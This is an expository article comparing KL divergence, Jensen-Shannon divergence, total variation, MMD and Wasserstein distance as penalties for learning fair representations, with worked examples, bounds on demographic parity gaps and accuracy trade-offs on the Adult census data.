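# Choosing a dissimilarity measure for fair representations: KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, integral probability metrics and Wasserstein distance

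## Fair representations and the need to compare groups

In machine learning, fair representation learning re-encodes data about people so that two groups, such as men and women, look alike in the new encoding. Any model later trained on the encoded data then treats the groups alike on average. Training the encoding requires a measure of how far apart the groups still are, such as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance or maximum mean discrepancy. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral Probability Metrics*, call the choice of measure the key to the whole method. All of these measures equal zero when the groups match exactly, but they can behave so differently when the groups don't match that training succeeds with one and never starts with another.

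### One case: predicting income

A common test case is the Adult data set, which contains census records of 45,222 people and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) uses 14 attributes per person and takes gender as the sensitive attribute S, the group membership that should not influence predictions. Deleting the gender column is not enough, because other columns correlate with gender and the deleted information still affects decisions through them (Edwards and Storkey, 2015, *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*).

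An encoder is a learned function h, usually a neural network, that takes a person's attributes X and outputs a vector Z = h(X). That vector is the representation. (Some encoders take S as an input too.) A prediction head f is a model that someone trains later with Z as its only input; here it outputs 1 for "earns more than $50,000" and 0 otherwise. Write P₀ for the distribution of Z among women and P₁ for its distribution among men. The demographic parity gap of the head is

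gap(f) = | E₀[f(Z)] − E₁[f(Z)] |

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over P₀ and P₁. If a head predicts a high income for 30% of men and 12% of women, its gap is 0.18. And if P₀ equals P₁, the gap is zero for every head that anyone could build, since equal distributions give every function the same average.

Fair representations are useful because the guarantee covers every head trained on them. Someone who controls the final model can constrain its predictions directly, but the people who hold the data often don't control that model and may not know what it will predict. Zemel and colleagues described an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, that builds the encoder, and vendors who get only the encoded data and train whatever they like on it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) described a data owner who has to guard against two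 kinds of vendor, an indifferent one that cares only about accuracy and an adversarial one that tries to discriminate. The guarantee applies to any head that either kind of vendor trains.

Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a representation could be reused for a new task. They removed age from the Adult data, trained an encoder with income as the target, and then trained a new linear head to predict age from the resulting representation. Compared with a linear predictor on the raw data, accuracy was less than 7% lower and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

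Demographic parity is a contestable target, though. Zemel and colleagues note that an employer could satisfy it among interviewees by deliberately inviting unqualified members of the protected group and expecting them to fail. Parity can also reduce accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a head predicts positives at the same rate in both groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the actual proportions of positives). This is because a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and the rate at which the head predicts positives, and a single prediction rate cannot be close to two base rates that are far apart. The bound applies whichever dissimilarity measure is used. For example, if 30% of men and 10% of women earn above the threshold, the two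 error rates sum to at least 0.20, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

### From prototypes to adversaries

Zemel and colleagues built on a 2011 proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others. That proposal already had the two-step structure, but it assumed that somebody would supply a measure of similarity between people, and it gave no way to encode people outside the original data. Zemel's encoder assigned each person, with certain probabilities, to one of K prototypes. The fairness penalty added up, over the prototypes, the absolute difference between the groups' average assignment probabilities, so computing it required only averaging over a finite list. On the Adult test data the largest such difference was 0.0027. However, the representation was essentially categorical, and in 2015 two teams replaced it with vectors from neural networks. Edwards and Storkey trained an adversary,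 a second network that predicts S from Z, while training the encoder to make those predictions fail. They adapted the idea from work on transferring models between data sources and from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) instead added a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, which has a closed formula. Edwards and Storkey wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer each approach.

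### The training objective

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, set out the objective in two forms. The supervised form trains the encoder together with a head for a known task:

minimise over h and f:  L(f ∘ h) + λ · D(P₀, P₁)

Here L is the task loss, such as the cross-entropy of the income predictions, D is the dissimilarity measure, and λ (lambda) is the fairness weight. The reconstruction form puts a decoder g in place of the head:

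minimise over h and g:  L_rec(g ∘ h) + λ · D(P₀, P₁)

The decoder tries to rebuild the person's original data from Z, and L_rec measures the error, for instance as squared error. Edwards and Storkey's loss has a task term and a reconstruction term with separate weights, and setting either weight to zero removes that term.

The reconstruction form uses no income labels, so it suits a publisher who does not know the eventual task. But Louizos and colleagues warn that if the sensitive attribute correlates with the label someone later wants to predict, a representation trained without that label can be useless for predicting it. They therefore used the label in training wherever they had it, which makes the method less general.

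The first term is needed to keep the representation useful, because an encoder can minimize D by mapping everybody to the same vector, say h = 0. P₀ and P₁ are then the same single point, so every measure equals zero. The gap of every head is also zero, since a head with a constant input produces the same output for everybody. This representation is perfectly fair but contains no information about them. Kim and colleagues add that if any encoder reaches D = 0, applying a further function to its output also gives D = 0, whatever information that function destroys.

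The fairness weight λ sets the trade-off between the two, but the same value, such as λ = 1, sets a different trade-off under each measure. Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while Wasserstein distance grows with the scale of Z and has no fixed upper bound.

### Two families of measures

Most of the candidates for D belong to one of two families. An f-divergence compares the two distributions through the ratio of their densities. A density p(z) gives probability per unit of volume around the point z. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the divergence is

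D_φ(P₀ ‖ P₁) = E₁[ φ( p₀(Z) / p₁(Z) ) ]

(The literature usually writes f for this function, hence the name.) Where the densities agree, the ratio is 1 and the contribution is zero. Three members matter here:

- KL divergence, with φ(t) = t ln t: KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) = ∫ p₀(z) ln( p₀(z) / p₁(z) ) dz. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P₀ puts probability somewhere that P₁ puts none.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: JS(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M), where M is the even mixture of P₀ and P₁. Since M covers everything that either group covers, the value is always finite.
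- Total variation, with φ(t) = ½|t − 1|: TV(P₀, P₁) = the largest value of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)| over all events A.

An integral probability metric (IPM) has no ratio in it. One fixes a class V of functions, called discriminators, and looks for the one whose average differs most between the groups:

IPM(P₀, P₁) = sup over v in V of | E₀[v(Z)] − E₁[v(Z)] |

The demographic parity gap has this same shape, with the head in the place of v, which is why IPMs lead so directly to guarantees about later predictions. The choice of V makes the metric:

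- If V holds all functions of slope at most 1, the IPM is the Wasserstein distance W. A classical theorem (Kantorovich-Rubinstein) equates it with a transport cost: W(P₀, P₁) = the minimum of E‖Z₀ − Z₁‖ over all ways of pairing the probability in P₀ with the probability in P₁.
- If V holds the functions of norm at most 1 in the space that a kernel k generates, the IPM is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel is a similarity score for two points, such as the Gaussian kernel of width 1, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the supremum then has an explicit solution: MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 E[k(Z₀, Z₁)], where the primes mark a second, independent draw from the same group. In words, it is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity across groups.
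- If V holds all functions with values between 0 and 1, the IPM is total variation again.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that, apart from a trivial case, total variation is the only measure that is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence. Results about one family therefore mostly don't transfer to the other.

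Conventions differ by factors of two between papers, so their numbers can't always be compared directly. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the discriminators for total variation range from −1 to 1, which doubles its value. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) omits the factors of ½ from the Jensen-Shannon formula, although the value of ln 2 in its example is correct only with them. Zhao and Gordon and the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) include these factors.

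### Having densities and having samples

All of these formulas are about distributions, but a person training an encoder has only a list of vectors. There may be a few thousand each for women and men, and perhaps a few dozen of each in a single training step.

From a list of representations, one can average any given function, and with a decent number of people that average is close to the true one. An IPM requires little more than such averages, though one still has to find the best discriminator, which can be hard when the class V is rich. A ratio of densities is harder to estimate. With continuous vectors, practically no woman in the sample has exactly the same Z as any man. If one treats the two samples as if they were the distributions, every point has probability in one group and none in the other, so the ratio is always zero or infinite, even when both samples come from the same distribution.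 To get a usable ratio, one first has to model the densities or train a model to estimate the ratio, and the result depends on how good that model is.

Sometimes there is no density to model. If a smooth network turns 14 numbers into a vector of 60, its outputs lie on a surface of at most 14 dimensions. That surface has no volume in the 60-dimensional space, so probability per unit of volume is not defined on it. Arjovsky and colleagues make this argument about image generators, and it applies equally to encoders. The usual fix is to add noise to the output. Louizos and colleagues do something similar, with an encoder that outputs a small Gaussian cloud for each person instead of a single point.

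Sriperumbudur and colleagues favour IPMs for practical reasons. They report that a standard estimator of KL divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions, whereas one can estimate Wasserstein distance by solving a linear program and MMD by plugging the samples into a formula. However, IPMs are not all equally easy to estimate. *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs* (Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues, 2018) reports that the number of samples needed to estimate Wasserstein distance grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, while the number needed for MMD does not depend on the dimension.

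### Two points on a line

The measures behave differently even when the representation is a single number. Suppose the encoder maps everyone in group 0 to 0 and everyone in group 1 to θ (theta), and training can change only θ. Arbel and colleagues use this setting for MMD. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar setting for the other measures, with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through the arithmetic.

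Take θ different from 0. Neither group has a density, but one can put the probabilities of the two points into the formulas instead.

- KL: at the point 0, group 0 has probability 1 and group 1 has probability 0. The logarithm of 1/0 is infinite, and so is the divergence. The same happens in the other direction.
- Jensen-Shannon: the mixture M has probability ½ at each point. KL(P₀ ‖ M) is therefore ln(1 / ½) = ln 2, KL(P₁ ‖ M) is the same, and their average is ln 2 whatever θ is.
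- Total variation: the event "Z = 0" has probability 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so the value is 1.
- Wasserstein: there is only one way to turn one group into the other, which is to move all the probability a distance |θ|.
- Squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1: the similarity within each group is 1 and the similarity across groups is exp(−θ²/2), so the formula gives 2(1 − exp(−θ²/2)).

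Gradient descent depends on the slope of the measure, which is how fast its value changes with θ. For squared MMD the slope is 2θ exp(−θ²/2). Each table cell gives the value, with the slope in brackets.

| Measure | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ∞ (none) | ∞ (none) | ∞ (none) |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.693 (0) | 0.693 (0) | 0.693 (0) |
| Total variation | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
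| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 (1) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |
| Squared MMD, width 1 | 0.235 (0.88) | 1.729 (0.54) | 2.000 (0.00004) |

Suppose each training step moves θ downhill by 0.1 times the slope. With Wasserstein distance, a start at θ = 5 reaches 0 in 50 steps. KL divergence has no slope to follow. With Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation, θ never moves, because two groups at distance 0.5 get the same value as two groups at distance 5. This is also roughly why an encoder stops improving against an adversary that already separates the groups perfectly.

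With squared MMD, the number of steps depends on the starting point. From θ = 2 it takes about a dozen steps to get below 1. From θ = 5 it takes nearly 60,000, because the kernel similarity at that distance is almost zero and a small move hardly changes it. A kernel of width 5 would raise the slope at θ = 5 to about 0.24, so the original kernel is too narrow for that distance. Near zero, squared MMD works better than Wasserstein distance. Its slope shrinks and θ settles, while the Wasserstein slope stays at 1, so steps of a fixed size keep overshooting zero.

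The table should not be read as a ranking, because two single points are the worst case for any measure built on density ratios. If the groups are instead Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at θ, KL divergence is θ²/2. Its slope at θ = 5 is then 5, the steepest of any measure here. KL divergence failed in the two-point case because single points have no densities, but an encoder with noise in its output does produce densities.

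There are three questions to ask about any measure before adding it to the objective. Does it need densities, and if so, where will they come from? How close is an estimate from a finite sample, or from a single training batch, to the true value? How does its gradient affect the encoder during training, both when the groups are far apart and when they almost coincide?

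## What a small distance promises about later predictions

Training almost never brings the dissimilarity measure D to zero. It usually stops at a small value such as 0.02, and the data owner needs to know how large a demographic parity gap a later head could still have. The answer depends heavily on which measure D is. We assume for now that the data owner knows the true distributions P₀ and P₁, because estimating them from a limited sample adds further error.

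### Total variation is the worst gap

A head that outputs 0 or 1 picks out a region A of the representation space, the region where it outputs 1. Its rate of positive predictions in each group is the probability that the group puts on A, so

gap(f) = | P₀(A) − P₁(A) |

Total variation is the largest value of this expression over all regions A, so it equals the largest gap that any classifier could produce.

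The same limit holds for heads that output a score between 0 and 1. The difference in average score is ∫ f(z) (p₀(z) − p₁(z)) dz. It is largest when f is 1 wherever p₀ exceeds p₁ and 0 everywhere else, which is again a yes-or-no classifier.

For example, suppose a representation has only three values, a, b and c, with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% for women and 40%, 30% and 30% for men. A head that outputs 1 only at c accepts 30% of men and 20% of women. This gap of 0.10 equals the total variation, and no other head has a larger gap.

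Madras and colleagues proved the bound by treating a head's output as an adversary's guess about S. An adversary's score is its rate of correct guesses among women plus its rate among men, minus 1. If a head favours one group, an adversary that reuses that head's output scores exactly the head's gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as much, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every head.

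McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, express this using the balanced error rate, the average of the adversary's error rates in the two groups. The gap of any head is at most 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error rate that any adversary can reach. In the example, an adversary that guesses "man" only at c misclassifies 20% of women and 70% of men. Its balanced error rate is 45%, which gives 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 again. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, state the equivalent result for accuracy, that total variation is at most α exactly when nobody can predict S with a balanced accuracy above ½ + α/2. With a total variation of 0.10, the highest possible balanced accuracy is therefore 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

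These guarantees require the best possible adversary. If one network fails to predict S, a stronger one may still succeed. McNamara and colleagues point out that someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to test with a weak adversary, because that makes the representation look fair.

### Ratios and qualified people

A small total variation limits the difference between two acceptance rates but not their ratio. If a head accepts 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap is only 0.01, but women are accepted at half the rate of men. That would fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

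McNamara and colleagues proved a separate bound for the ratio. It depends on η, the highest probability of belonging to group 1 given any value of Z. If the groups are equally large, group 0's acceptance rate is at least (1 − η)/η times group 1's. With η = 0.55 that is 82%, just enough to satisfy the rule. But η is a worst case over all values of Z, so one rare value that occurs almost only in group 1 brings the bound close to zero while hardly changing total variation.

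Demographic parity also doesn't specifically protect qualified people. Shen and colleagues note that even with a perfectly fair representation, a head can treat the qualified members of the two groups completely differently. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, but the qualified women are those with Z = 1 and the qualified men are those with Z = 0. A head that accepts everyone with Z = 1 accepts half of each group, including every qualified woman and no qualified man. Shen and colleagues proved that this kind of unfairness must be small if the representation both hides S and predicts the target well. In this example Z doesn't predict the target well, since half of the people at each value of Z are qualified.

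### Bounds from KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence

KL divergence also bounds every head, by way of total variation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ √( KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) / 2 )

A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees that no head has a gap above √0.01 = 0.10.

The bound for Jensen-Shannon divergence follows in two steps. The mixture M lies halfway between the groups, so the total variation between P₀ and M is half of that between P₀ and P₁. Pinsker's inequality then gives KL(P₀ ‖ M) ≥ 2 (TV/2)² = TV²/2. The same holds for P₁, and averaging the two gives JS ≥ TV²/2, or

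TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ √( 2 JS(P₀, P₁) )

with natural logarithms. A value of 0.02 now allows a gap of up to √0.04 = 0.20, twice as much as the same value of KL divergence.

When two distributions are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of their KL divergence. The two bounds therefore nearly coincide for the same pair of groups, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is not the weaker measure. A data owner who switches measures must still change the target value. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, KL divergence must fall to 0.005 and Jensen-Shannon divergence to 0.00125.

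Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. The bounds exceed 1 once KL divergence passes 2 or Jensen-Shannon divergence passes 0.5, and they are then useless because the gap can never exceed 1.

The converse of Pinsker's inequality fails, because KL divergence can be large even when total variation is small. Suppose the groups match except that one woman in a thousand has a representation that no man has. KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) is then infinite, although no head can have a gap above about 0.001. A large KL divergence is therefore poor evidence of unfairness. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it never exceeds total variation.

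### Groups of unequal size

Some authors penalise the mutual information I(Z; S), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, use the fact that it equals a Jensen-Shannon divergence in which each group has its actual share of the population as its weight, instead of ½. If π is the share of group 1, applying Pinsker's inequality to each part gives

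gap(f) ≤ √( I(Z; S) / (2π(1 − π)) )

When the groups are equal in size, this is the earlier Jensen-Shannon bound. At a mutual information of 0.02, the limit is 0.20 for equal groups, 0.21 for the Adult data, where about a third of the people are women, and 0.46 when the smaller group makes up 5% of the population. The same mutual information guarantees less when one group is rare, because rarity alone can make mutual information low.

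The published bound of Gupta and colleagues is about twice as loose for small values. They limit the gap by the integral of |p₀ − p₁|, which is twice the total variation. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) still relies on their theorem to cover every later model.

McNamara and colleagues give another information-based bound, which uses the uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. It gives the same 0.20 at a mutual information of 0.02 when the groups are equal in size, but never reaches zero when they are unequal. For the Adult data, it allows a gap of up to 0.51 even if Z contains no information about gender, because it doesn't separate what Z reveals about gender from how easy gender is to guess when most people in the data are men.

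### Heads inside the discriminator class

For an integral probability metric (IPM), the bound takes one line. If the head f belongs to the class V of discriminators, then

| E₀[f(Z)] − E₁[f(Z)] | ≤ sup over v in V of | E₀[v(Z)] − E₁[v(Z)] | = IPM(P₀, P₁)

because f is one of the functions over which the supremum runs. There is no square root and no constant, so an IPM of 0.02 guarantees a gap in average score of at most 0.02. The guarantee covers only the heads in V, however. Kim and colleagues point out that in the reconstruction form of training, someone picks the heads after the encoder is finished, so the data owner can't simply choose V to match them. Nor is a huge V a good solution. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, explain that a larger class detects more complex differences but is harder to compute and gives noisier estimates.

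If a head lies slightly outside the class, the guarantee weakens only slightly. Let κ (kappa) be the largest distance from any permitted head to its nearest discriminator, where distance means the largest difference between their outputs at any point. Kong and colleagues proved that the gap in average score is then at most

IPM(P₀, P₁) + 2κ

They state it for continuous attributes such as age, but the same argument works for two groups. Replacing f by its nearest discriminator v changes each group's average by at most κ, and the two groups' averages of v differ by at most the IPM, so their averages of f differ by at most the IPM plus 2κ. With an IPM of 0.03 and κ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05. A small class of discriminators can also control a much larger class. Kim and colleagues and Park and colleagues have theorems of this kind for discriminators made of a single sigmoid or ReLU unit.

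For maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a head with norm B in the kernel's space is B times a discriminator, so its gap in average score is at most B times the MMD. Training usually penalises the squared MMD, so one has to take the square root before applying this bound. For example, a squared MMD of 0.0004 gives an MMD of 0.02.

Wasserstein distance works the same way, with slope in place of norm. If the head's Lipschitz constant is L, then f/L has slope at most 1 and belongs to the class, which gives

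| E₀[f(Z)] − E₁[f(Z)] | ≤ L · W(P₀, P₁)

This also follows from the transport cost. If we pair each woman with a man so that the average distance between partners is W, the average scores of the two groups differ by at most L · W, because the scores of two partners differ by at most L times the distance between them.

A Wasserstein distance therefore gives no guarantee unless L is known. If W = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.04 for a head of slope 2, but for a head of slope 50 the bound is 1, which is no restriction. A data owner who publishes the representation doesn't control how steep the vendors' heads are. W also depends on the units of Z. Dividing every coordinate by 100 divides W by 100, but a vendor can get the same predictions as before with a head 100 times as steep.

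The following table applies the bounds to one pair of groups, two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose centres are 0.2 apart.

| Measure | Value | Heads covered | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.080 | all | 0.080 |
| KL divergence | 0.020 | all | 0.100 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.005 | all | 0.100 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.200 | average scores with slope at most ¼ | 0.050 |

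The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has a maximum slope of ¼, and its actual gap in average score is 0.041. Wasserstein distance has the largest value in the table but gives the tightest bound, 0.050, which holds only for heads whose slope never exceeds ¼. A head that accepts everyone above the midpoint between the centres has a gap of 0.080, well over that bound.

### Average scores and cut-offs

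That last head uses a cut-off, and cut-offs are the main weakness of the Wasserstein guarantee. Suppose the representation Z is a single number between 0 and 1, equal to 0.499 for everyone in group 0 and 0.501 for everyone in group 1. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.002. If the head outputs Z as its score, the average scores also differ by 0.002. But if a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the gap in approval rates is 1, the largest possible.

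The bound is still correct here, but it doesn't apply to a cut-off, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 fails in the same way, with a value of about 0.002. Total variation is 1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum of ln 2, so both reveal the problem.

Kim and colleagues write both kinds of gap as a difference in the average of φ(f(Z)), with a different φ for each. This is the gap in average score if φ leaves the score unchanged, and the gap in positive predictions if φ is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it. The IPM bound requires the combined function φ(f(z)) to be in V, but with the cut-off φ this function usually isn't in any class of smooth functions.

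We can recover part of the guarantee by assuming that in one group the score has a density of at most C, so that it can't pile up at the cut-off. Replacing the cut-off with a ramp of width δ and slope 1/δ adds an error of at most Cδ. The ramp's gap is at most W/δ, where W is now the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores. Choosing δ to minimize the sum of these bounds gives a gap of at most 2√(C · W) for every cut-off. With W = 0.002 and C = 2, this bound is about 0.13, which is far better than 1 but more than sixty times the gap in average score.

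### Function classes as people's preferences

Which gap matters depends on how the score affects people. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, make this precise by interpreting an IPM's discriminators as utility functions. They compare the groups' distributions of predictions, whereas the previous bounds compared representations. If the prediction sets a person's salary, a discriminator v gives that person's satisfaction with it, v(salary).

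They then ask the reader to imagine judging a prediction model before they are born, without knowing their own group, attributes or preferences. The model counts as fair to within ε if, for every utility function in V, the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most ε. This is equivalent to requiring an IPM of at most ε, where the choice of V determines whose preferences count.

In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, a person whose satisfaction rises steadily with salary barely notices the difference, but a person who needs 0.5 to pay the rent can pay it in one group and not in the other. Wasserstein distance uses only utilities that rise or fall gradually. Kolmogorov distance, which Rychener and colleagues identify with the standard definition of demographic parity for scores, uses only step functions, so it equals the largest gap between the groups over all cut-offs. Total variation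 uses every utility between 0 and 1, including step functions.

Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective conceptual reason to prefer Kolmogorov distance to other IPMs. That seems right in the abstract, but the application often gives a reason to choose one. For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, job interviews and bail, a guarantee about average scores is not enough, because groups with similar average scores can still receive favorable decisions at different rates.

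### The cost in accuracy

Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on the groups' summed error also has a version for heads that satisfy parity only approximately. Write b₀ and b₁ for the base rates and Err₀ and Err₁ for the head's error rates in the two groups. Then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ | b₀ − b₁ | − gap(f)

The proof for exact parity needs one more step here because the head's two prediction rates may differ. The distance from b₀ to b₁ is therefore at most Err₀ plus the gap between those rates plus Err₁.

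In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn above the threshold, a difference of 0.197. The summed error is therefore at least 0.197 for a head with a gap of zero and at least 0.097 for a head with a gap of 0.10.

Zhao and Gordon tested this by training a network with an adversary, using several weights for the adversarial loss. The table gives their results and the minimum that the inequality implies.

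| Adversary's weight | Gap | Minimum summed error | Actual summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and added only 0.020 to the summed error. Raising it from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by just 0.004 more and added another 0.065 to the error. The theorem can't explain the second increase in error, because the minimum hardly moved. The heavy penalty probably destroyed useful information.

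The inequality applies whichever measure the encoder minimised, but only some measures guarantee a small gap when their value is small. If KL divergence is 0.02, every head has a gap of at most 0.10, so on Adult every head has a summed error of at least 0.097. A small Wasserstein distance sets no such minimum on the error. If the label coincides with the group, a cut-off between the representation's two values, 0.499 and 0.501, predicts the label perfectly, with a gap of 1. An encoder trained with Wasserstein distance may therefore seem to avoid the trade-off only because steep heads can still have a large gap.

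*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) refines this result by giving a minimum for the cross-entropy of any fair classifier. This minimum is larger when the groups are closer to equal in size. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) instead aligns the groups separately among people with a positive label and among people with a negative one. This lowers the minimum error, and the head's gap need not exceed the difference in base rates, but it may stay as large as that difference.

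### When parity improves accuracy

All these minimums refer to the recorded label. If that label is biased, a parity constraint can bring predictions closer to the truth. Rychener and colleagues proved that if the probability of a positive label given the attributes X does not depend on the group, then at least one of the most accurate predictors satisfies parity. If this condition holds for the outcome of interest but not for the recorded label, imposing parity enforces a known property of a most accurate predictor of that outcome.

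In their example, a person has one relevant attribute, equal to 0 or 1, and belongs to one of two groups. The true outcome is positive with probability 0.3 or 0.7, depending only on the attribute. The recorded label is accurate for one group, but in the other it is positive with probability 0.4 regardless of the attribute. The most accurate predictor of the recorded label never gives that second group a positive prediction, and it gets 35% of the labels and 40% of the true outcomes wrong. With a parity constraint, the best predictor follows the attribute and gets 40% of the labels but only 30% of the true outcomes wrong. This is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's inequality, because the groups' base rates differ for the recorded label but are equal for the true outcome.

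The condition is demanding, and nobody can check it from the data, because the data don't include the true outcome. Equal base rates are not enough either. Rychener and colleagues describe an employer who predicts skill from college grades and age group. Grades determine the skill of younger applicants, while the skill of older ones depends on work experience that the employer can't see. Both groups are equally skilled on average. The most accurate predictor uses grades for younger applicants and predicts the average for every older one. This violates parity, because the predictions vary among younger applicants but not among older ones. The best predictor that satisfies parity also ranks older applicants by their grades, so their salaries vary with something unrelated to their skill.

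## KL divergence and the need for densities

A KL divergence of 0.02 between the groups limits the gap of every head to 0.10, but to establish that value the data owner needs the densities p₀ and p₁ and has only samples. Methods based on KL divergence and related divergences differ mainly in how they get the densities and what they assume to do so.

### Two samples give infinity

Two samples of continuous vectors practically never share a point, so the ratio of their probabilities at each sampled point is zero or infinite. Suppose three women have the representations 0.31, 0.47 and 0.90, and three men have 0.30, 0.48 and 0.88. The groups have similar values, but each woman adds ⅓ ln(⅓ / 0) to the KL divergence, making it infinite. It would also be infinite if the groups were far apart, so it gives the encoder no gradient.

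One could sort the values into bins and compare the counts, assuming that each density is roughly constant within a bin. This works well in one dimension with ten bins. With eight coordinates, ten bins per coordinate make 100 million cells for the 45,222 people in the Adult data. Unless the representations cluster tightly, most occupied cells hold a single person, so the ratio there is zero or infinite again.

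### The two directions

KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) averages the logarithm of p₀/p₁ over group 0, so places where group 0 has nobody don't count. Suppose the representation has only two values, a and b. Women are split evenly between them, while 99% of men have a and 1% have b. Then

- KL(women ‖ men) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61
- KL(men ‖ women) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64

If no men remain at b, KL(women ‖ men) becomes infinite, while KL(men ‖ women) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69. The largest possible gap barely changes, from 0.49 to 0.50. KL(women ‖ men) heavily penalises representations that women have and men lack, and KL(men ‖ women) penalises those that men have and women lack. There is rarely a reason to treat the groups differently, so some methods add the two divergences together.

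### How noise sets the value

Noise in the encoder's output gives the groups densities. Suppose group 0 sits at 0 and group 1 at θ, and the encoder adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to both. At a point z, the logarithm of p₀/p₁ is ((z − θ)² − z²)/(2s²), which equals (θ² − 2θz)/(2s²). Since z averages zero in group 0,

KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) = θ² / (2s²)

with slope θ/s². The other direction gives the same value. For θ = 1:

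| Noise s | KL divergence | Slope | Total variation (largest gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.000 |

Going from s = 0.1 to s = 0.01 multiplies the divergence by 100, although a head can already separate the groups almost perfectly at s = 0.1. With little noise, the slope of the KL divergence is also too steep for stable training. If each training step moves θ by 0.1 times the slope, then θ shrinks by a tenth per step when s = 1. When s = 0.1, the first step takes θ from 1 to −9 and the second takes it to 81. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the opposite problem when the groups are far apart, because its slope is then too small.

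An encoder can also lower KL divergence by shrinking the whole representation while the noise stays the same. Under Wasserstein distance a vendor could undo such shrinking with a steeper head. Here that doesn't work, because multiplying the vectors by 100 multiplies the noise as well. The guarantee covers only the noisy vectors, though. If the data owner publishes the noise-free outputs, the divergence in this example is infinite again. (Noise also makes some certificates from limited data possible, as a later section explains.)

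### Estimating densities or their ratio

A kernel density estimator puts a Gaussian bump on each person's representation and averages the bumps. This assumes the density is smooth at the scale of the bumps' width h. In effect it adds noise of standard deviation h to the sample, so the choice of h affects the estimated KL divergence as strongly as s does above. For two tight clusters at distance 1, the estimated divergence is about 1/(2h²).

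Nearest-neighbour estimators adapt the width to the data. For each woman i, one measures the distance ρᵢ to her nearest neighbour among the other women and the distance νᵢ to her nearest neighbour among the men. With n women, m men and d coordinates, the estimate is

KL ≈ (d/n) · Σ ln(νᵢ / ρᵢ) + ln( m / (n − 1) )

If few men are near a woman, νᵢ is large compared with ρᵢ and the estimate rises. The method assumes that the density hardly changes between a person and their nearest neighbour.

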